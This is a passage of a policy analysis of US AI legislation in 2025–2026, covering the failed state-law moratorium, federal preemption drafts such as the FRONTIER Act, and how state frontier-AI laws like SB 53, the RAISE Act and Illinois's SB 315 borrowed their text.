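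The obvious reply is that few bills become law. Of the laws MultiState had counted by late November 2025, only about 26 put duties on private companies that build or use AI. Two frontier laws passed in 2025 and one more in 2026. Bullock notes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the transparency rules California, New York and Illinois enacted are substantially identical. Illinois's audits are the main addition.

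This reply doesn't fully answer the argument. Laws accumulate from year to year, and companies pay lobbyists to follow bills that fail as well as bills that pass. A single law can also affect the whole country, since a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each state. Frazier and Thierer objected that SB 1047 would have let California dictate AI development everywhere. But that objection would be just as strong if SB 1047 had been the only AI bill in the country. The number of bills adds little to the logical case against frontier laws. It probably adds more to the political case, because a thousand bills sound more chaotic than three similar laws.

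### How child safety helped to defeat the 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, writes that the moratorium would have overridden every state AI law except those of general application, and replaced them with "essentially nothing". SB 53 and the RAISE Act had not yet become law, and the moratorium would have blocked both.

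A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions that have little to do with money. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee therefore tied the moratorium to broadband grants. States would have had to comply with the moratorium to get money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program.

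Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had campaigned for online safety laws for children, and her state has a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She first negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium that exempted both kinds of law. Then she abandoned the deal because she thought its wording still put those protections at risk. On July 1 the Senate voted 99-1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

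Blackburn objected to the moratorium on behalf of children and musicians, but her amendment also left states free to pass SB 53 and the RAISE Act. This is the best evidence that present-harm laws have protected frontier laws. If states had passed only frontier laws, she would have had much less reason to fight the moratorium.

The margin exaggerates how much senators cared, since many probably joined the winning side once the deal had collapsed. Governors and attorneys general of both parties had also objected to losing state powers, and some would have objected whatever the laws were about. Still, the moratorium was close to passing until a senator with laws on present harms to defend turned against it.

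### The December 2025 order

President Trump next tried to curb state AI laws without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws. States with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some BEAD money under the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also called for a proposal for federal legislation that would leave state laws on child safety and data centers in place.

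These exemptions gave state legislators a reason to prefer some AI bills to others. Suppose a legislator in a Republican state could sponsor either a chatbot bill that protects children or a frontier bill. The president had approved of state action to protect children but had offered no such protection to frontier bills. The exemptions could therefore displace frontier bills even where committees have time for both.

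It is hard to see in the record whether the order affected state agendas, though. Brennen expected many chatbot bills in 2026 with or without the order, and legislators kept proposing frontier bills after it. The order would presumably matter most in the three Republican states that considered frontier bills and passed none, but they might have rejected the bills without encouragement from Washington.

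Opponents of the order mostly argued about who has the power to make law. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws or ban state regulation. Democratic Senators Brian Schatz and Chris Murphy introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal the order. In a press release, Murphy's office called the state laws commonsense safeguards and accused Trump of protecting the profits of AI billionaires.

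On March 20, 2026, the White House published its framework for federal legislation, in which it called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The same day, EPIC objected that the framework protected people too little and promoted dangerous AI systems. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Colorado had repealed that law two months earlier. EPIC replied that the FTC, too, lacks the power to override state law.

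### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In exchange, it would have required large frontier developers to write and follow safety plans and report serious incidents. It would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for evaluating AI models, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

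Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to Bullock. Trahan agreed after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. The two sponsors wrote an article for Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it they named the frontier laws and proposals of California, New York and Illinois, called many of them "serious work", and argued that AI's risks cross state lines.

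The draft resembles the deal Leicht had recommended, in which state laws are given up in exchange for federal frontier rules. It suggests that present-harm bills could also help by giving companies and their allies a reason to compromise. The more state laws companies have to obey, the more they and their allies should be willing to concede to remove them, and here the concession was a federal frontier law. But Trahan's stated reason for the draft was Mythos. Without Mythos, preemption might have remained a Republican proposal with no frontier rules attached.

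The override covered any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development included almost everything a company does to a model before release, such as choosing training goals, training it and testing its safety. The override did not cover laws of general application or rules on what happens after release. The draft would have overridden a law requiring developers to assess a model's catastrophic risk before releasing it, but probably not one requiring employers to tell applicants about hiring software.

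Readers disagreed about which laws the draft would override. DLA Piper's *US Federal*, a law firm's analysis, said that laws on companion chatbots would remain in force but that the three frontier laws might not. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the frontier laws. DLA Piper's reading fits the text better, since the frontier laws regulate how companies assess models before release. On that reading, frontier laws were the clearest targets of the override, even though bills on present harms made up most of the patchwork.

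Bullock expected the override to reach much further. He thinks courts would probably ask what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, California had banned the sale of meat from pigs it considered inhumanely treated. The Supreme Court held that a federal law on slaughterhouses overrode the ban, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. A state law might likewise apply to companies that operate chatbots, but if they could comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the law regulates development.

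By this test, Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override Texas's HB 149, Colorado's replacement law and California's law on disclosing training data. He was less sure about state laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's.

### Bullock's case for and against the draft

Bullock, who works mainly on catastrophic risk, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. His main reason is that a federal agency can write and enforce detailed rules much better than states can.

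Bullock uses Illinois's audits as his example. The state's law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards but gives no agency clear power to define them. Each developer pays its own auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. Under the federal draft, CAISI would license auditors, set minimum requirements for their work and write rules on conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for published safety plans. California's law sets no such minimum, and xAI complies with it by publishing what Bullock calls a bare-bones document.

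He also wants the federal government to start building expertise now. If AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, he argues, only the federal government could manage it, and it can't train the necessary staff in a few months.

Bullock considered the draft's rules on whistleblowers and audits weak, but slightly better than none. The draft protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, and a dangerous project may not break any law. It was also unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate.

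He judged the draft "net-negative as written" because of the override. He worried most about laws that states had yet to pass. As AI becomes more dangerous, he expects states to adopt rules in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026, and the draft would have blocked them. States have also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so the draft might have left the country with the rules of 2026 indefinitely.

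His political objection was that the draft endangered some present-harm laws protecting children and offered no child-safety rules in exchange. Laws that protect children have powerful supporters, so he thought this made no sense as a strategy for passing frontier rules.

Whether he is right about the balance depends on what states would do in those three years. The override would have expired, which weakens his argument about an indefinite lock-in, although Congress could have renewed it. Events since he wrote support his forecast. Newsom's recommendations of November 2026, for instance, would go far beyond SB 53. The benefits also depended on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had shown little interest in AI safety.

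### Who opposed the draft

The Washington Examiner reported objections to the draft from industry, labour and civil society. Bullock joked that it was a true compromise because everyone hated it. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". A House Democratic commission on AI said the bill didn't "meet the enormity of the moment".

Sacha Haworth, head of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". She accused it of trading away laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection for nothing, so she evidently did not count frontier rules as a return.

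Groups worried about advanced AI also opposed the draft, even though it contained federal frontier rules. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI cited state laws on children and consumers in their objections. The Alliance's head, Brendan Steinhauser, welcomed the attempt but wanted states to keep leading on AI protections. These groups had their own reasons to dislike the draft, and laws on present harms gave them a more popular argument against it.

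### The FRONTIER Act separates the two kinds of law

The sponsors responded by exempting more present-harm laws from preemption. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which dropped most of the draft's other subjects. The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would have to hire a licensed independent organisation to assess whether their safeguards are good enough. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

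The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It would leave states free to protect minors, regulate how companies use AI and decide what their own agencies buy. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The word "new" made it unclear whether the bill would override those three. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, wrote that it would take precedence over new state laws but did not mention any effect on older ones.

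The patchwork argument was first about a thousand bills of every kind, but it was later used to support a bill that would mainly preempt state laws on catastrophic risk, of which there were only a handful. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, still warned about a patchwork of fifty states in the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), although only three states had passed frontier laws by then.

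This change tested the coalition against preemption. Child-safety groups had helped protect frontier laws when a single override threatened both those laws and child-safety laws, but the July bill gave these groups what they wanted. Bullock had predicted that if Congress overrode only state frontier laws and replaced them with equivalent federal rules, most of the AI safety community and the child-safety advocates would support the bill or stay neutral.

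Some groups did support the bill. Endorsements collected on Capitol Releases include those from Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI systems, and the Alliance for a Better Future, which called the bill "a serious step forward".

Others kept fighting for state frontier laws. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, ARI (2026) and many other groups asked for binding federal safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. The signers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which worry mainly about extreme risks, as well as Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, which are better known for their work on children, consumers and families. The letter is almost entirely about catastrophic risk and mentions chatbots and children only as one of several other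 subjects that deserve attention.

The letter supports the normalisation claim better than the 2025 vote does. Blackburn protected frontier laws as a side effect of protecting children and musicians, whereas these groups asked for frontier rules directly, two months after the House bill exempted laws on minors. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the Senate was working on its own framework and might have left out the exemptions. The letter also cited that summer's incidents with AI agents, which could have persuaded the same groups without any earlier work on chatbots.

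The coalition also cannot take full credit for stopping preemption in 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Later that month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). A Congress that passes so little is unlikely to override state laws, regardless of who defends them.

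### The position in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, as Giella reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026). On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. It calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal rules would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Obernolte, whose support may have depended on preemption, has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

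Two other proposals followed within weeks. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, and three members of the House released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three proposals would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table draws on Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
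|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main rule | No binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before each release | Models must meet government safety standards |
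| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which they think is far too slow.

They call it a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" that none of the three includes preemption. The defenders of state laws probably contributed to the shift, but so did the election and a series of alarming incidents. It may not last, because companies can still press for a weaker national rule. In October, a leaked draft that Anthropic had been showing to legislators turned out to be much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act, as Hashim reported in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines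 its 'safety first' approach* (2026).

A federal floor could also lead to lawsuits. Suppose a state requires an audit every year but lets developers choose any auditor, while federal law requires an audit every two years by a licensed one. The state's audits are more frequent, but the federal ones may be stricter. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which law is "more protective". If a federal agency that disliked state regulation made that decision, a floor could override more state laws than its drafters intend.

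As of early December, Congress has not passed a general override of state AI laws. Trump's order remains in effect, but no court has accepted the theory that existing federal law overrides state AI laws. The July FRONTIER Act is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Any successor will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and McQue, in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026), expects stiff opposition from the administration. That opposition may be less predictable than a year ago, because the White House has itself told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

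## Definitions and legal tools carried from one law to the next

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) showed that the Great American AI Act's rules for frontier developers closely followed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, even though the Act would have overridden those laws. Legislators often copy each other because wording that has already got past lawyers, lobbyists and a governor is less trouble than new wording. Present-harm laws could help frontier bills by supplying definitions, duties and penalties for drafters to reuse. If this has happened, frontier laws should share clauses with present-harm laws.

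Shared wording and shared mistakes are better evidence that one bill borrowed from another than shared ideas are. Two drafters can independently decide that companies should report accidents, but they are unlikely to choose the same long phrase, and even less likely to make the same mistake.

### What the three frontier laws require

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December and a set of agreed amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole first version and replaces it with provisions close to SB 53. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

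All three laws apply to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have more duties. The main one is to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages models it uses only internally. The three laws list the same ten topics for the framework to cover, in the same order. New York's drafters adjusted the wording, so a developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one.

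| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, reviewed yearly | Same | Same, from January 2028 |
| Report on each new model | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
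| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Yearly, from January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

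Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. But the main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that concealed an incident would not face them.

The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A company can't punish them for telling the attorney general that its work poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and give them monthly updates on its response.

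Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the yearly audit the most significant difference between SB 315 and the other two laws. SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to check whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, model reports and truthful statements. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough to make the model safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it carefully.

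### What came from SB 1047 and from the companies

Much of this text began in SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which Newsom vetoed that year. The bill would have required a safety protocol, which it defined as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing a model's risks. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a framework with the same phrase. Both texts call for a yearly review and require developers to publish major changes within 30 days.

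SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk revises SB 1047's definition of "critical harm". Both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and acts by a poorly supervised model that would be crimes if a person committed them. Both exclude harm from information that people could easily get elsewhere. SB 53 added models that evade human control and raised the threshold for damage from $500 million to $1 billion.

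SB 53 dropped SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It instead requires developers to describe how they decide whether to release a model and to follow that description.

Some of the content also came from what the companies were already doing. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature wrote that the major developers had voluntarily adopted published frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently. New York's legislature repeated the finding almost word for word. SB 53 also lets developers put the required report on a new model in the "system card" or "model card" that they were already publishing with new models. For a company that did all this, SB 53 mostly made its existing practices mandatory.

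Incident reporting changed more. SB 1047 would have made developers tell the attorney general about any theft of model weights that clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53 and the two laws that copied its definition, a theft or loss of control counts as an incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. That may be why Newsom, in his September 2026 order, asked for advice on making companies report more such incidents.

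The audit in Illinois's SB 315 resembles SB 1047's in its details. Developers must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, as SB 1047 would have required. The auditor must check whether the company has made senior staff responsible for compliance by its employees and contractors, which SB 1047 would have required companies to do. An earlier law on present harms, New York City's, has required yearly bias audits of hiring software since 2023, but SB 315's wording is much closer to SB 1047's.

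Illinois's version is weaker in one respect, because its attorney general can see only a redacted audit, while SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the unredacted one. Illinois legislators also postponed the law's effective date from 2027 to 2028, and clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets after Anthropic and others raised concerns, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

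### How the states copied one another

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois legislators were already using California's drafts before it became law. One of their earlier bills, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, has findings that repeat SB 1047's. Another repeats SB 53's finding that smaller companies' models might one day need regulation too. In February 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced a frontier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which proposed a public computing cluster called "ILCompute". SB 1047 and SB 53 had each proposed a "CalCompute". SB 315 does not include the cluster.

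Illinois also copied a filing requirement from New York, including an apparent drafting error. Both states require large frontier developers to file a statement naming their main owners and three contacts, and both penalize anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing one. Both laws define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model", and New York's drafters seem to have combined the two defined terms by mistake.

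New York probably adapted this clause from an older law. It requires disclosure of the former owners of "such owner" but has no earlier reference to an owner. This wording would make sense in a clause first written to register some other kind of property or business.

The table gives an earlier source for each main element of the three laws.

| Element | Earlier source |
|---|---|
| Definition of AI (California, New York) | International definition, then SB 1047 |
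| Definition of AI (Illinois) | International definition, then a 2024 law on digital replicas |
| Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, then SB 1047 |
| Revenue threshold | Probably California's consumer privacy law |
| Definition of catastrophic risk | SB 1047 |
| Published safety framework | Companies' own policies, then SB 1047 |
| Report on each new model | Companies' model and system cards |
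| Incident reports | SB 1047 |
| Whistleblower protection | General employment law, then SB 1047 |
| Independent audit (Illinois) | SB 1047 |
| Registration (New York, Illinois) | Probably an older registration law |
| Ban on misleading statements about risk | General consumer protection law |
| Enforcement by the attorney general | Consumer and privacy law, then SB 1047 |

SB 1047 already contained eight of these thirteen elements. Four others came from company practice or from laws unrelated to AI. The revenue threshold, for example, has almost the same wording as the one California's privacy law uses to define which businesses it covers. That law's threshold began at $25 million. Only one of the thirteen elements, a definition in one state, came from a present-harm AI law.

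Frontier law therefore takes very little of its text from present-harm AI laws and a great deal from an earlier frontier bill, which counts against the normalisation claim. Later drafters found far more to copy in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, than in the 18 AI laws he signed in the same month. One of those 18 requires developers to publish information about their training data, so legislators who voted on SB 53 had some experience of transparency rules for developers. But SB 1047 also had a publication duty, and it was much closer to the one in SB 53.

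Similar wording can show that Illinois copied from California, but not whether a legislator voted for SB 315 more readily after voting for a deepfake law. SB 1047's drafters may also have taken ideas from older laws and reworded them, which a comparison of wording could miss. Wiener introduced SB 1047 about two months before Colorado's 2024 bill appeared, so Colorado's law can't have been its original model, although that law also made companies report to the attorney general, in its case about discrimination.

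### Illinois's definition of AI

SB 315 takes its definition of artificial intelligence from the Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, a 2024 Illinois law about computer-made copies of performers. That definition, in the Illinois General Assembly's *815 ILCS 550/5*, describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

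The wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international body of mostly rich countries. Colorado's 2024 law used a close variant. An early version of SB 1047 did too, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, before legislators changed the definition to the form that California and New York now use. A similar definition in two state laws is therefore weak evidence that one state copied the other. Illinois is different because SB 315 names the law it borrowed from.

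A likely reason is that one senator, Edly-Allen, worked on both subjects. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances measure to protect artists from AI* describes a bill she carried to clarify the digital-replica law, in language that the actors' union and the Motion Picture Association approved. In May 2026 she filed an amendment that replaced SB 315's text and referred to the definition in the digital-replica law. Normalisation worked here much as its supporters expect, since she applied what she had learned about AI law on one subject to another.

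Borrowing the definition has little practical effect. If Illinois deleted it, SB 315 would almost certainly cover the same companies, because the 10²⁶ threshold determines which models count. The cross-reference could even cause trouble later, because legislators who changed the definition to settle a dispute over singers' voices might unintentionally change the frontier law too.

### Why little came from Colorado

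Colorado's 2024 law on present AI harms was the most detailed state AI law of its time, which made it an obvious source of tools for drafters of frontier laws. But several of its tools don't fit the problem that frontier laws address.

Colorado divided duties between developers and deployers, such as a bank that uses a model to assess loans. The frontier laws have no such category of deployer, and they use the word "deploy" differently. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to others, and the bank would have no duties.

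The duty of reasonable care appeared in both kinds of bill. Colorado's law required it to prevent discrimination, and SB 1047 required it to prevent critical harm. It is the ordinary standard of negligence law, so each bill could have included it without borrowing from the other. None of the three frontier laws includes the duty, and Colorado has since repealed its version. On due care, SB 53 and the RAISE Act retain only a legislative finding that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care", which imposes no duty by itself.

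Colorado also gave companies a defence in court if they found and fixed their own violations and otherwise followed the AI risk management framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a similar one. Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots similarly gives suppliers a defence if they have a detailed safeguard policy, according to MLex. A separate Illinois frontier bill went further than either and would have shielded developers who published a safety protocol from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly.

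None of the three enacted frontier laws offers this kind of defence. A large developer must explain how it takes account of national and international standards, but following them does not excuse a violation. California and New York do let their regulators accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting system. In Illinois, a federal rule can substitute for the whole act, but only if it also requires equivalent independent audits.

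The frontier laws also lack cure periods, which give a company time to fix a violation before the state can penalise it. Colorado's replacement law allows 60 days, which makes sense for a law about notices because an employer can send a missing notice late. A developer can't undo the theft of its model's weights in 60 days, although a grace period could work for a late report. The frontier laws have a narrower protection, which covers misleading statements a company made reasonably and in good faith.

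The clearest similarity between laws on present AI harms and laws on frontier AI is enforcement by the attorney general. Only the attorney general can seek the main civil penalties under the three frontier laws, as under both of Colorado's AI laws. California makes an exception for whistleblowers, who can sue a frontier developer that retaliates against them. Business groups generally prefer enforcement by the attorney general alone to lawsuits by individuals. Many state privacy laws also take this approach, so the drafters of the frontier laws could have got the idea from many sources.

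### California's SB 813

SB 813, the California law on AI auditors that Newsom signed in September 2026, also brings frontier AI text into broader AI law. According to GovBuddy's copy of the enacted text, *SB 813* (2026), the law gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how an AI auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider auditors' expertise and conflicts of interest, and write procedures for suspending those that fall short. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

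SB 813 covers AI systems of every kind, so an approved organisation could examine a hiring tool, a children's chatbot or a frontier model, but nobody is required to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system that passed an audit under the agency's standards, the audit result is relevant but does not decide the case. The law carries out a main recommendation of the governor's panel on frontier AI, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

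Earlier versions of the bill were more ambitious. The bill came from the verification group Fathom, and a January 2026 version would have created a state commission on AI standards, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Another version would have had the commission write two sets of standards, a minimum based on California law and an advanced one for systems well above that minimum, according to a California Assembly analysis. Neither the commission nor the standards survived. Virginia's legislature similarly considered licensing verification organisations but settled for a study, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

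Some of SB 813's wording comes directly from SB 53. Under SB 813, an organisation that removes confidential material from a report must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 imposes the same duty on frontier developers in the same words. SB 813 also forbids auditors to accept payment that depends on the result, in a phrase nearly identical to one in Illinois's SB 315. Those two bills were before their legislatures in the same year, so it is hard to tell which used the phrase first.

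This borrowing may matter more for frontier regulation than Illinois's definition does. Companies that need California's new audits of chatbots' risks to children will pay auditors to learn how to test AI models, and SB 813 gives the state a way to recognise competent auditors. If California later requires audits for catastrophic risk, some of the auditors and standards will already exist. But testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm takes different skills from testing whether a model can help make a bioweapon, and few auditors are likely to have both.

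### Safety plans and audits in chatbot bills

Chatbot bills have also started to use the methods of frontier laws. As of October 2025, none of the new chatbot laws required risk assessments or audits, according to MLex. By early 2026, Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska had chatbot bills that would require companies to report publicly on their safety protocols and on incidents, according to Gluck and Fryc's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's model bill would go further by requiring independent tests before release. Illinois's *HB4705* would require large chatbot providers and large frontier developers to report safety incidents through the same system.

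The timing fits the idea that chatbot drafters learned from SB 53, which wrote requirements for published safety plans and incident reports into state law in September 2025. But they also had older examples to follow, since regulators have long required safety tests for drugs and cars. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill supported by many consumer groups, treats chatbots as products that need similar oversight. Without matching text like that in SB 813, the evidence that the drafters borrowed from frontier law is only suggestive.

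If drafters of chatbot bills borrowed from frontier laws, those laws helped present-harm bills, which is the reverse of the normalisation claim. The borrowing could still help frontier bills later. A Republican legislature that required published safety plans for chatbots would have accepted the main tool of SB 53, even if nobody there had debated catastrophic risk.

### How copied text carries exemptions

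Legislators who copy text from another law often copy its exceptions too. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that technology companies had heavily influenced many state chatbot bills. The bills introduced in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely followed SB 243, California's 2025 chatbot law, which consumer advocates consider friendly to industry. Some of the laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots they appear to regulate.

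Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that all but one of the bills it examined exempt chatbots that sit inside another service. A company that offers a companion chatbot as a separate app would have to follow the usual safety rules and report to the state when it refers users to mental health resources. If a social network put a similar chatbot in its messaging app, the bill might not apply. Google and Meta both have large services of this kind and could escape the rules. The bills also limit when victims can sue, a valuable protection for the companies given the 75 or more lawsuits NPR counted over alleged harm from chatbots.

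A legislator who copies such a bill may not notice the exemption, or may accept it because another state already has. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that state chatbot laws are already broadly similar. Similar laws are easier for companies to follow, which weakens the patchwork argument, but an exemption that appears in many of them can come to seem standard.

Frontier laws have copied limits from one another. SB 53 counts damage towards its billion-dollar threshold only if it comes from a single incident. If criminals used a frontier model to carry out twenty separate thefts of $100 million each, none would meet the threshold, even though the total would be $2 billion. New York and Illinois copied both this rule and SB 53's decision to fine only large developers.

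Drafters can fix such gaps when they notice them. Georgia's chatbot bill was the only one in Transformer's group without the exemption for chatbots inside other services. The Great American AI Act took most of its frontier rules from the states but dropped the words "single incident". It would also have required companies to report some dangerous incidents before anyone had been hurt.

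## How legislators come to sponsor frontier bills

A legislator still has to introduce copied text. If the normalisation claim is right, most sponsors of frontier bills should have started with present-harm bills. Six legislators led the best-known frontier bills of 2024 to 2026.

| Legislator | Frontier bill | Which kind of AI bill came first | Earlier experience with technology | Outside help |
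|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener (Democrat, California) | SB 1047, SB 53 | Frontier | Wrote a net neutrality law | AI lab staff, founders, advocacy groups |
| Alex Bores (Democrat, New York) | RAISE Act | Unclear | Worked in the industry | Unclear |
| Mary Edly-Allen (Democrat, Illinois) | SB 315 | Present-harm | Deepfake and digital-replica bills | Secure AI Project |
| Daniel Didech (Democrat, Illinois) | SB 315 | Unclear | Unclear | Secure AI Project |
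| Sarah Lightner (Republican, Michigan) | HB 4668 | Both on the same day | Unclear | Secure AI Project testified |
| Doug Fiefia (Republican, Utah) | HB 286 | Both in the same session | Worked at Google; wrote a data law | AI experts, child-safety groups |

Only Edly-Allen clearly took the path that the normalisation claim predicts. Wiener began with frontier risk, and the two Republicans took up both subjects together. These six legislators are a very small sample, which leaves out some sponsors. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* also marks frontier bills in Massachusetts, Nebraska, Tennessee, Vermont and Virginia.

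### Edly-Allen's path from deepfakes to frontier models

Edly-Allen's first AI bills were about deepfakes. In 2023 she championed HB 2123, a law that lets victims sue the makers of deepfakes, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. In 2024 she worked on two bills about AI copies of artists. By the time she sponsored SB 315 in 2026, she had spent about three years negotiating over AI.

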